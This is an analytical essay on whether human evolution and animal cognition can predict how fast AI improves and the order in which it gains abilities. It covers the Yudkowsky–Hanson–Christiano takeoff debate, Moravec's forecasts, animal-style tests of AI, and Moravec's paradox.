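Yudkowsky's main claim is that later improvements did not become much harder than earlier ones. It took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early hominin with a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to us. Three named fossils prove little, as he concedes, because nobody can say how much cleverer each was than the last. So he adds an argument from genetics. Suppose a mutation raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N:

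- its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2s
- if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations.

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes 875 generations. If the advantage were 0.3 per cent, the chance would be 0.6 per cent and the spread would take ten times as long. So if each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, hominin evolution would have almost stopped. But the formula measures advantage in offspring, and a tiny gain in intelligence could bring many more offspring if everyone preferred the wittiest mate. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken the inference.

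Natural selection shaped hominin brains, but no hominin could redesign its own neurons. An AI that could improve its own algorithms would get better at improving them as it went, so Yudkowsky expects its progress to accelerate sharply. His argument assumes only that hominin evolution did not slow down, so explaining away the apparent jump from ape to human does not refute it. The argument also requires a machine that is good at AI research, and we can't infer from fossils when someone will build one.

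### Brains grew first and technology later

| Event | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago (disputed) | 450 cm³ |
| First handaxes | 1.8 million years ago | 600 to 900 cm³ |
| Brains reach modern size | 200,000 to 300,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |
| First farming | 11,000 years ago | About the same |
| Writing | 5,300 years ago | About the same |
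| Industrial Revolution | 250 years ago | About the same |
| First person in space | 1961 | About the same |

Hominins made handaxes for more than a million years and changed them only modestly, while their brains grew by half or more. Later, people went from stone blades to spacecraft with no growth in their brains. The "few million years" from ape to astronaut therefore combines slow brain growth with much faster technological growth, which mostly came afterward.

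Genes can't explain much of the faster process. People began farming about 440 generations ago, which is half the time a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs to spread in Yudkowsky's example. They also took up farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, all within several thousand years of the end of the last ice age. A warmer and steadier climate explains this better than the same mutation appearing in populations that had long been separated. Yudkowsky mentions evidence that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, but thinks much of that change may have involved traits like digesting milk.

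Hanson attributes the human advantage mainly to culture. In a 2011 summary of his position, reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made ours more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wide ranges gave us more use for it. In his view, humans then needed no great advance in brain design to pull ahead.

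Hanson also argues that chimpanzees never caught up because they couldn't acquire useful human genes, so any improvement in the brain stayed within one species. Farmers' neighbours could copy farming, and AI developers can likewise learn from each other, which is one reason he doubts that a single project would leave all the others behind.

Yudkowsky agrees that culture explains some of the gap between chimpanzees and humans, but he disagrees that humans have already gained most of what it offers. He thinks chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. Humans can't transfer skills that way either, but AIs might, so we may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. He points out that the printing press led to enormous gains long after people had speech and writing. These gains are good evidence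 against a single threshold, but they also support Hanson's view that growth speeds up when ideas spread more easily.

### Toddlers, apes and stranded explorers

Psychologists have compared apes with children too young to have absorbed much culture. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about objects, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or comparing quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68 per cent of the time and the orangutans 59 per cent. On social problems, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and the apes 33 to 36 per cent.

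The children therefore led in the abilities they needed to learn from others, as Hanson's explanation would predict. But many of the apes were adolescents or adults, while the children would soon get much better at problems about objects too. The apes were also at a disadvantage in the social tests, because a human rather than an ape demonstrated the solution.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes what happens to adults who lack the local culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, but their way of preparing it probably made it safe. Burke and Wills prepared it differently, ate large amounts and wasted away. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

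A whole group can also lose its technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. The group went without both for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them again. Henrich gives a similar explanation for the simple tools of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia, but some archaeologists dispute that isolation and a small population were the cause.

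These cases show that a human brain can do little without culture, but chimpanzees gain little from being raised in human culture. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech, and some chimpanzees have learned a hundred or more signs, but none has learned what an ordinary five-year-old knows. The ability to absorb culture must therefore depend on some difference in the brain. That difference could be quite small and still have made all the later technology possible.

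### What selection was rewarding

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be computer copies of human brains, which now looks unlikely. *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by Christiano, revisited some of Hanson's arguments for gradual progress. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Christiano as the new leading advocate of that view.

Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument is that evolution was not selecting for technology, for two reasons. Natural selection doesn't favor skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a great deal. On this view, technology was a by-product of selection for other things, and a by-product can improve abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage.

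In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah compares this to a physics student who picks up abstract algebra unusually fast. Someone who measured only the student's algebra would see a sudden leap, although the student had been improving steadily at physics.

Richard Ngo, who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is not fully convinced. He gives three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture, with rough probabilities for which matters most:

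- it isn't much use without other mental and social skills close to ours (40 per cent)
- it would be useful, but selection doesn't favour it directly (45 per cent)
- it is too complex for them to evolve (15 per cent).

Only the explanation given 45 per cent fits Christiano's argument well. If culture is useless until other skills are in place, progress could be abrupt even under steady selection for culture. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p. The skill then lasts 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90 per cent, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Small improvements in copying therefore bring larger and larger gains. One commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others. As copying improves, a species would keep the easy skills first and the hard ones later, so its total stock of skills might still grow smoothly.

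Ngo also doubts that developers will always find the simple changes that would make AI much more useful. Many researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in *Perceptrons* (1969). If someone discovers a neglected idea only after computers have become very powerful, it could cause a larger jump in capabilities than it would have earlier.

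Yudkowsky granted in a 2021 reply to Christiano that selection for technology might change the path, but he thought the human case was still evidence about intelligence. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other hominins produced brains that could also build nuclear reactors. So a fairly small change to an ape's brain can add a huge range of abilities at once, and AI developers might stumble on a similar change. He is right that such designs exist. But developers have strong commercial reasons to look for useful systems along the way, so they are less likely to go straight from a system like a chimpanzee to one like a person.

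### Keeping what each generation learns

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) gives a more specific reason for the human leap. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training had been improving them. People who expect one often point out that evolution built brains that learn, and that human learning then far outpaced evolution.

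Pope argues that most animals' learning is almost entirely lost when they die. The members of a generation go through billions of steps of learning, but their offspring inherit only slightly different genes. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, each generation could start where the last one finished, so progress ran at the speed of learning instead of the much slower speed of genetic change.

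AI training has never had this bottleneck. Developers can save a network's parameters, copy them exactly and continue training from there. A network also learns much of human culture from the start because it trains on human writing. If Pope is right about what caused the human leap, AI has already had the same gain, and we have no reason to expect it again. AI could still progress very quickly by other means, such as by speeding up AI research, but the hominin record would not be evidence for that.

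Pope draws too sharp a contrast between humans and other animals. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, and humpback whales pick up songs from each other, so passing on learning was not enough to produce a civilisation. AI may also not yet have gained all it can from passing on learning. Developers can copy a trained model perfectly, but they don't automatically combine what its many copies learn at work. If they found a good way to do so, progress might speed up again, as Yudkowsky's remark about being only 1 per cent past the threshold suggests.

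### How smoothly AI has improved since 2020

AI now has its own record to compare with these arguments. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated time horizons for models going back to 2019. Adding METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 gives:

| Period | Growth in time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4 (2023) | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 6 to 7 months |
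| GPT-4 (2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 5 minutes to 1 hour | 6 to 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) to Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 1 hour to 12 hours | 3 to 4 months |

The time horizon grew almost 5,000-fold in less than six years through a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. The main departure from the trend is that doubling has become faster. Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, also sped up in 2024 without a single large jump, and METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic describes another increase in pace.

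This favours Christiano's view of how ability grows when developers are selecting for it. But the measurements would miss a modest jump. METR's range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.6 alone covers about two years of progress at the earlier rate. Both measures are also averages over many tasks, so they can rise smoothly even if a model suddenly gains one important ability.

Steady growth in ability doesn't guarantee steady effects on the world either. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output has recently grown about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which it takes more than twenty years to double, so neither doubling has happened. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that he expected output to stay close to its usual course until AI abruptly overturned everything, and the economic figures so far are compatible with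 that too.

The recent acceleration is harder to count as evidence for either Yudkowsky or Christiano. If AI systems caused it by helping with research, it is an early and fairly gradual case of the feedback Yudkowsky described, which hominins never had. Christiano also expects AI to speed up its own development, but through a series of increasingly useful systems, which is closer to what developers have built since 2020.

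## Testing whether AI abilities arrive in evolutionary order

Some forecasters expect machines to acquire abilities in the order that animals did, reaching the level of an insect, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. If they are right, they could judge how far away human-level AI is by working out which animal today's machines most resemble.

That prediction combines two claims. The first is that machines will match one animal's abilities before they acquire those of the next. The second is that if machines are at mouse level, the time left to reach human level depends on what separates a mouse from a person. The second claim depends on the first, because a machine that proves theorems but can't clear a table isn't at the level of any animal, which leaves no starting point for measuring the remaining distance.

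### From lizards to people by 2040

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991). He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each about a decade after the last. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, written around 2008, he gave each generation a computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Expected in 1991 | Computing power | New ability |
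|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000 to 2010 | 20,000 MIPS | Runs fixed programs for simple chores |
| Mouse | 2010 to 2020 | 100,000 MIPS | Learns from reward and punishment |
| Monkey | 2020 to 2030 | 5 million MIPS | Rehearses tasks in a simulation |
| Human | 2030 to 2040 | 100 million MIPS | Reasons in the abstract |

Moravec illustrates the stages with a robot making beef Stroganoff. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow while chopping, the owner has to find it somewhere else to work. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, and a collision makes it less likely to repeat the method it just tried, so it gradually switches to its other hand. The third generation practises in a simulated kitchen first. Engineers give the fourth a reasoning program that works on the simulator's tidy description of the room.

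On this scale, a person has 1,000 times the computing power of a mouse, which is about ten doublings. If computing power doubles every one or two years, the last two stages take 10 to 20 years.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, also compared the largest nervous systems of each period with the memory of large computers. Worms had a few hundred neurons about 570 million years ago, and computers had a few hundred bits of memory around 1940. Humans have about 100 billion neurons, and he expected computers to have 100 billion bits by 2005. Evolution took 570 million years to cover this range and computers would take 65, which makes computers about nine million times faster. He rounds this to ten million.

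He acknowledges that matching one bit to one neuron is arbitrary. If a neuron were equivalent to a thousand bits, computers would reach each stage about 23 years later but move through the stages at the same rate. A bigger problem is that the comparison considers only size, so it predicts the order of abilities only if abilities depend on size.

Moravec also changed his dates. His later slides, *Robots*, predicted lizard-like robots for 2020 and robots like larger mammals for 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power to match a brain in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by 2020 or 2030.

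Cotra made a similar comparison in passing. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people saw. Her arithmetic can be reproduced for GPT-3, which uses about 10^12 FLOP/s when it runs at a person's reading speed, about three word-fragments a second. That is also her estimate for a mouse's brain. But she assumes machines are ten times less efficient than brains, so GPT-3 is equivalent to a tenth of a mouse's brain, or about a hundred honeybee brains.

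Other writers compare AI with animals without giving dates. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in 2024 that researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before working out how to control AI much smarter than people. Max Bennett, in *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), divides the evolution of the human brain into five breakthroughs: steering, learning from reward, simulating events before they happen, modelling other minds, and speaking. Bennett uses them mainly to explain what each kind of brain added, but a reader could also treat them as a checklist of abilities to look for in machines.

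### Theorems before housework

AI reached some of the newest human abilities first, including mathematics and programming, and by late 2026 it was very good at them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days.

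AI can also do a good deal of ordinary professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so it doesn't measure whether machines can do physical tasks such as carrying shopping upstairs.

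It would have been hard to foresee any of this by ranking models among the animals. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, a round figure for a leading model of 2026, on 30 word fragments per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the model has about 7 × 10^11 parameters, four times as many as GPT-3. By Cotra's estimate, it is equivalent to half a mouse. Better algorithms may have removed her tenfold penalty since 2020, but that would only raise the model to four or five mice, compared with a thousand for a person.

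Moravec's forecast was about robots, so the proofs and programs are not evidence against it. He knew in 1991 that reasoning was ahead of robotics. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, played chess at grandmaster level, while the best robotics could offer was a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately and join the robots in the last generation of robots he forecast. So even the best-known forecaster to rank machines by comparing them to animals did not think a robot's rank showed how well computers could reason.

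Moravec also expected that by about 2010 a robot vacuum cleaner would map a home, recharge itself and empty its own dustbag. In 2018, iRobot began selling one that did all three. He expected robots that could do most simple chores by 2020, but that has taken much longer.

Robots have made more progress at walking than at housework. In 2022 researchers in Zurich reported that ANYmal, a four-legged robot, had hiked a mountain trail in about the time recommended for people. In April 2025 a humanoid robot called Tiangong Ultra finished a half-marathon in Beijing in two hours and forty minutes, with one fall and three battery changes, while the fastest man took just over an hour.

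In the same month, the startup Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. In October, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid for the home. 1X planned to have a human operator guide Neo remotely through chores it could not yet do alone. These results are all more than a year old, so they are a minimum for what robots could do by the end of 2026. At the time of these results, language models were already writing much of the world's new software, but the lizard-level robot that Moravec had expected by 2010 still needed human help with some chores.

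Some of the later stages in Moravec's forecast began before the first was complete. He expected robots to begin rehearsing in simulation at the monkey-level stage, in the 2020s. By 2019 researchers had trained the robot ANYmal to walk in a simulation and transferred the skill to the real machine. Moravec had imagined something harder, a robot that simulates the room around it and uses the simulation to plan its next job. Even so, simulated practice helped robots learn basic movement, which he had placed two generations before simulated rehearsal.

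He also wrote in Scientific American that he would be proved wrong if robots had enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lacked particular animal or human skills. He estimated that matching a human brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. A V100 chip, which went on sale in 2017, performs about that many arithmetic operations per second, and no robot since then has been able to look after itself in a cluttered shed as a mouse does.

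That looks like the result he described, though an arithmetic operation isn't quite the same as one of his instructions. Robots have kept improving as researchers trained them better, so the result doesn't imply that brains contain some principle that computers lack. His figures covered the computation needed to run a finished mind but not to train one, so they couldn't show when robots would acquire a skill, even if the estimate for the brain was right.

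### Machines in an animal laboratory

Comparing a chatbot with a cat is mostly guesswork unless both can attempt the same task. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a way to give AI systems versions of the tests psychologists use with animals. At the time, AI could beat people at many games, but no single program could handle as wide a range of tasks as many animals can.

The environment is a simulated square arena, 40 units on each side, with simple physics. The program controls a ball one unit across. It gains points by touching green and yellow balls and loses them by touching red ones. It also loses points slowly as time passes, which encourages speed, as hunger does in animals. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and blocks to recreate an experiment.

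The full set has 300 tests, each with three variants, in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. In the first level, the program only has to reach the food. The third level adds obstacles. The eighth tests object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight, and the tenth includes problems that require a tool.

More than 60 entrants competed in the first Animal-AI Olympics in 2019, and none of them saw the tests in advance. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues compared the entries with children. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 watched a two-minute video, played 40 of the tasks and did significantly better than the best programs. One of the two leading entries had trained for 70 million steps, according to *The Animal-AI Environment*, a 2025 paper on a newer version of the test environment.

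*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) calls the results disappointing. The best entries did significantly worse than a child in every category except reaching food, telling larger amounts from smaller ones, and "internal modelling", which tests whether a program can find its way after the lights go out.

Language models did no better when researchers first tested them in the arena. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of what was in front of it and replied with short commands, such as turning 90 degrees or moving ten units forward. It could write down its reasoning first. Each model tried each task three times, for a total of 12 attempts per level.

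The models often reached the food in the first two levels, occasionally succeeded in the fifth, sixth and eighth, and failed almost everything else. They never did better than the ten best entries from the competition, and the children clearly beat them overall. The researchers also showed each model a worked example on the first three levels. GPT-4o improved on two levels and Gemini got worse on two, with no notable gain overall.

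The set-up made the tasks harder for the models than for the children. The children saw a moving picture and could correct course at any moment, while the models saw only one still image after each set of commands. If a model turned to face the opposite way, it never saw food that had been beside it during the turn. Models often narrowly missed a target and had to turn back, and they could send no more than 30 sets of commands per task. They also started afresh on each task because longer sessions cost too much, so they couldn't learn from one task to the next as the children could.

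All three models date from the first half of 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. Their scores reflect that generation using awkward controls, and a current model might do much better. The scores also can't rank any model against a mouse, since the comparison was with children playing on a screen. They do show that in 2024, the same models that could write essays and working code had trouble getting round a wall to reach a green ball.

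Animal researchers have long dealt with tests that underrate their subjects. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives the example of dogs. Early experiments seemed to show that dogs lacked object permanence, but later studies that measured it in several ways suggest that they have it. An AI's low score in a simulated arena might likewise reflect poor steering rather than poor understanding, and the language-model study raises the same concern about some of its tasks.

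Developers are still working on object permanence in models that generate video. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, tested 14 of these models with 300 questions about whether hidden objects continue to exist and solid ones stay solid. They also released 1.5 million training examples, and a model they trained on them ranked first among models of its type. The scores come from human ratings and only rank the models against each other, so they don't show whether the top model is as good as a dog. Still, the decision to build such a large training set suggests that models didn't already have this ability.

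Animals are also ahead in how quickly they learn to act in a new place. *Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) describes mice that explored a labyrinth freely and then learned the way to a water spout in about ten tries. In another experiment, mice practised finding rewards in a repeating sequence of four locations. Once they had learned the pattern, they could use it on the first attempt at a new sequence. Language models can also learn a new pattern from a few text examples. So even quick learning has no single arrival date for machines, because it came earlier in text than in movement.

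### Putting a number on the order

How well two orders agree can be measured with Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair from a list of abilities. A pair agrees if the one that evolved first also came first in machines, and disagrees if it came second. If C pairs agree, D disagree and there are n abilities:

tau = (C − D) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if equal numbers of pairs agree and disagree.

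The following list is only an illustration. The evolutionary dates are rough, and someone else could reasonably choose other abilities or other levels.

| Ability | First appeared | Level required of a machine | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects by sight | About 500 million years ago | Match people at naming objects in a standard set of photographs | 2015 |
| Walking on land | About 370 million years ago | Hike a mountain trail at human pace | 2022 |
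| Grasping with hands | About 60 million years ago | Tidy a stranger's home as reliably as a person | After 2025 |
| Language | At least 100,000 years ago | Write several fluent paragraphs | 2020 |
| Mathematics | About 5,000 years ago | Calculate faster than any person | 1940s |
| Chess | About 1,500 years ago | Beat the world champion | 1997 |

Six abilities make 15 pairs. Sight came before walking in both columns, so that pair agrees. Language evolved long before chess, but machines mastered chess first, so that one disagrees. In all, 5 pairs agree and 10 disagree:

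tau = (5 − 10) ÷ 15 = −0.33

Machines acquired the abilities on this list in an order closer to the reverse of evolutionary order. But the list has only six abilities, and if the machine dates were shuffled at random, tau would be this low or lower in 169 of the 720 possible orders, nearly a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on how much a machine must do to count as having an ability. If mathematics counts only when a machine proves a famous open theorem, its date moves from the 1940s to 2026. Changing the standard for this one ability out of six raises tau to about zero (−0.07 if tidying a home comes after the proof, and 0.07 if it came earlier in 2026).

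A different list can reverse the answer. Bennett's five breakthroughs might be matched with these machines:

- steering: small robots that drove towards a light, around 1950
- learning from reward: TD-Gammon, a program that taught itself backgammon, in 1992
- simulating: MuZero, which learned to predict how a game would unfold and planned with its predictions, in 2019
- modelling other minds: GPT-4, which passed most simple tests of whether someone in a story holds a false belief, in 2023
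- speaking: GPT-3, in 2020.

Only the last two are out of order, so 9 of the 10 pairs agree and tau is 0.8. A random order would do at least this well only 4 per cent of the time. But the result depends on dating simulating to 2019, which is questionable because chess programs were already trying out moves in advance in the 1950s. With that earlier date, tau falls to 0.6.

Bennett's list leaves out walking, hands, arithmetic and chess, which cause most of the disagreement in the first list. Its early stages also require very little. The robots of 1950 steered towards a light, but Moravec compares them with bacteria, and no worm would survive for long with only their abilities. Anyone who picks both the abilities and the levels after seeing the dates can get a positive or a negative tau, so forecasters have reason to distrust any claim that AI is "following" or "reversing" evolution unless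 it rests on a list fixed in advance.

### Where machines did follow the order

The evidence for evolutionary order is better within particular kinds of AI. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, transformed image recognition in 2012, and its programs matched people on a standard image recognition test in 2015. Language models began to write fluently only in 2019 and 2020. For these two abilities alone, sight came before language, as it did in animals.

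The rest of deep learning's record fits evolutionary order less well. By 2012, deep networks were improving speech recognition at about the same time as image recognition, though only humans have speech. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, years before any program could write a decent page about the game. The early success with images may also owe more to the over one million labelled photographs researchers could train on than to anything about vision.

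Game-playing programs that learn by trial and error give clearer support. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen. It was far better than people at games that rewarded fast reactions, such as Breakout, but scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points. OpenAI Five was also better at quick fighting than at planning a whole match. In these programs, reacting came before long-term planning, as it probably did in animals. The exceptions are board games such as Go, where the program has the exact rules and can search ahead.

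Robots offer the most direct comparison. Moravec lists a series of machines alongside the creatures they resembled:

| Date | Robot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1950 | Grey Walter's "Tortoises" danced around a lighted recharging hutch | Bacteria |
| Early 1960s | The Johns Hopkins "Beast" patrolled corridors and plugged itself in | A large single-celled organism |
| 1980 | The Stanford Cart crossed 30 metres of obstacles in five hours | A slug |
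| Early 1990s | Several robots mapped corridors as they moved | The tiniest fish or a middling insect |
| 2000 | Moravec's own robots built detailed maps in three dimensions | A guppy |

For fifty years, robots did get better at finding their way in roughly this order. But he chose the animals afterwards, partly by comparing computing power, so the list was bound to look orderly. Shakey, a robot he mentions from the research institute SRI, fits the order badly. Around 1970 it could identify large blocks and reason about them, but it was worse at seeing and moving than many insects.

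Handling objects in controlled settings doesn't follow the evolutionary order either. Our ancestors walked on land for about 300 million years before primates evolved grasping hands, but industrial robots were moving hot metal parts in a car factory by 1961, decades before any robot walked well. They could do this because the parts always arrived in the same place. Robots that can handle whatever they find in a kitchen are coming after robots that walk, which does match the evolutionary order.

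Within one area of work, a forecaster can reasonably expect simpler versions of a skill before harder ones, such as a robot that follows a corridor before one that tidies a bedroom. Evolution adds little to that expectation, since engineers would expect the same without knowing about evolution. It also gives no reason to think that advances in software must come after advances in robotics. A company that waited for a robot as capable as a cat before preparing for AI mathematicians would have prepared too late.

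## Explaining why AI abilities do not match any animal's

By late 2026, machines could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but the latest household robots described above still needed help with chores. No animal has this combination of abilities. Researchers usually explain it by how long evolution spent refining each ability, by what people have recorded, or by which answers a computer can check. Because these explanations often agree, cases where they disagree are more useful for comparing them.

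### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because the brain's sensory and motor regions hold a billion years of experience of surviving, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suggested that it seems difficult only because we are still bad at it.

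The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument from how long different abilities took to evolve. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he noted that single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and vertebrates about 550 million years ago, while people have been writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded that moving around and reacting to the world must be the hard part, and that language and reasoning must be fairly simple for a creature that can already do both. So he started with insect-like robots and planned to work up to more intelligent ones.

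For most of those 3 billion years before vertebrates, though, there were no animals, so legs and eyes weren't evolving during most of that time. Brooks also expected reasoning to be easy once the older abilities were in place, but his argument doesn't explain how language models learned to reason without them.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would compare how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss the tasks that interest them and ignore those that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

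The choice of which tasks to discuss can make difficulty for people and difficulty for machines look negatively correlated when they are unrelated. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both people and machines, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people, and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100 tasks, difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for machines. But if researchers discuss all 50 tasks that are easy for only one side, and just 5 from each of the other two groups, they will find a correlation of −0.67.

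That undermines the popular version of the paradox, in which whatever people find hard is easy for AI. Moravec's own explanation, which is based on the evolutionary age of an ability, has different problems. Animals have sensed light for over half a billion years, yet a cheap light meter does it too. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives the example of communication, which is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do.

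Erdil's solution is to add a second condition. An ability should be hard to reproduce if it is old and selection has strongly rewarded improvements in it. Sight and movement meet both conditions, but communication doesn't, because an animal gains little from communicating well while the rest of its species communicates badly. Erdil also suggests identifying abilities that selection has not acted on by looking for a large gap between the best people and the average person with the same training. For example, one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's.

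On this basis Erdil predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, and writing or digital art before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Two years later the prediction looks good for mathematics and software. But Erdil also considered how much training data each job offers, and someone who considered only training data could have made much the same forecast.

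Computer vision fits the evolutionary explanation badly. Narayanan points out that it was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Researchers had started running neural networks on graphics chips, and the ideas they used mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. No one could have predicted from the evolutionary age of sight that this breakthrough was near. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, and that people who rely on the paradox to rule it out are falsely reassured.

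### What people wrote down

Erden's point about how much language people have recorded suggests that AI abilities may also depend on which skills have been recorded. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion word-fragments, which would take a person about 150,000 years to read. There is no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet glass, or how a shirt feels when a button is about to come off. The internet holds only a small fraction of even the knowledge that people could put into words, according to The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026). Some skills can barely be put into words. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle by reading a guide, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it.

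If data is what matters, machines should acquire well-recorded abilities first, however old those abilities are. Object recognition fits, given how many labelled photographs researchers had. Driving also fits, because although it depends on sight and movement, people can record it in bulk with cameras and sensors. Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. A car is also easier to control than a hand, since it needs only steering, acceleration and braking, while a hand can move in dozens of ways.

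Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that leading models did worse than most people when shown the puzzles as pictures. When the puzzles were described in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble seeing the puzzle. One would expect this of systems that learned mainly from text, though Moravec would have expected it too.

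The two explanations differ more in their predictions about robots. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with about 8 hours of data. If handling cloth is hard because evolution took so long to perfect hands, eight hours is surprisingly little. The figure leaves out the general training that the company gives its models beforehand, and turning a sock inside out is a much narrower task than doing laundry. The same robot couldn't attempt to turn a dress shirt the right way out and hang it up, because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. More data would not have helped with that, so some of the gap between robots and animals exists because animals have better hands.

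A lack of data can explain why machines are behind animals at movement, but not why animals need so little data to learn it. Erdil argues that leading AI systems already use more computation than a brain, and much more data, so they would be far more capable than us if they used both as efficiently as a brain does. Brains must therefore have better algorithms for at least some tasks, most likely for the skills that selection has worked on longest. On this view, evolution gave animals a way to learn movement from little experience, and robots need large amounts of data because they lack it.

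### Answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, earns a reward when one succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat the steps that led to it. According to a review by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), this became a major new stage of training in 2025, using rewards that a program can check automatically. A computer can mark millions of answers to mathematical or programming puzzles, for example. Models trained this way learned to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach failed.

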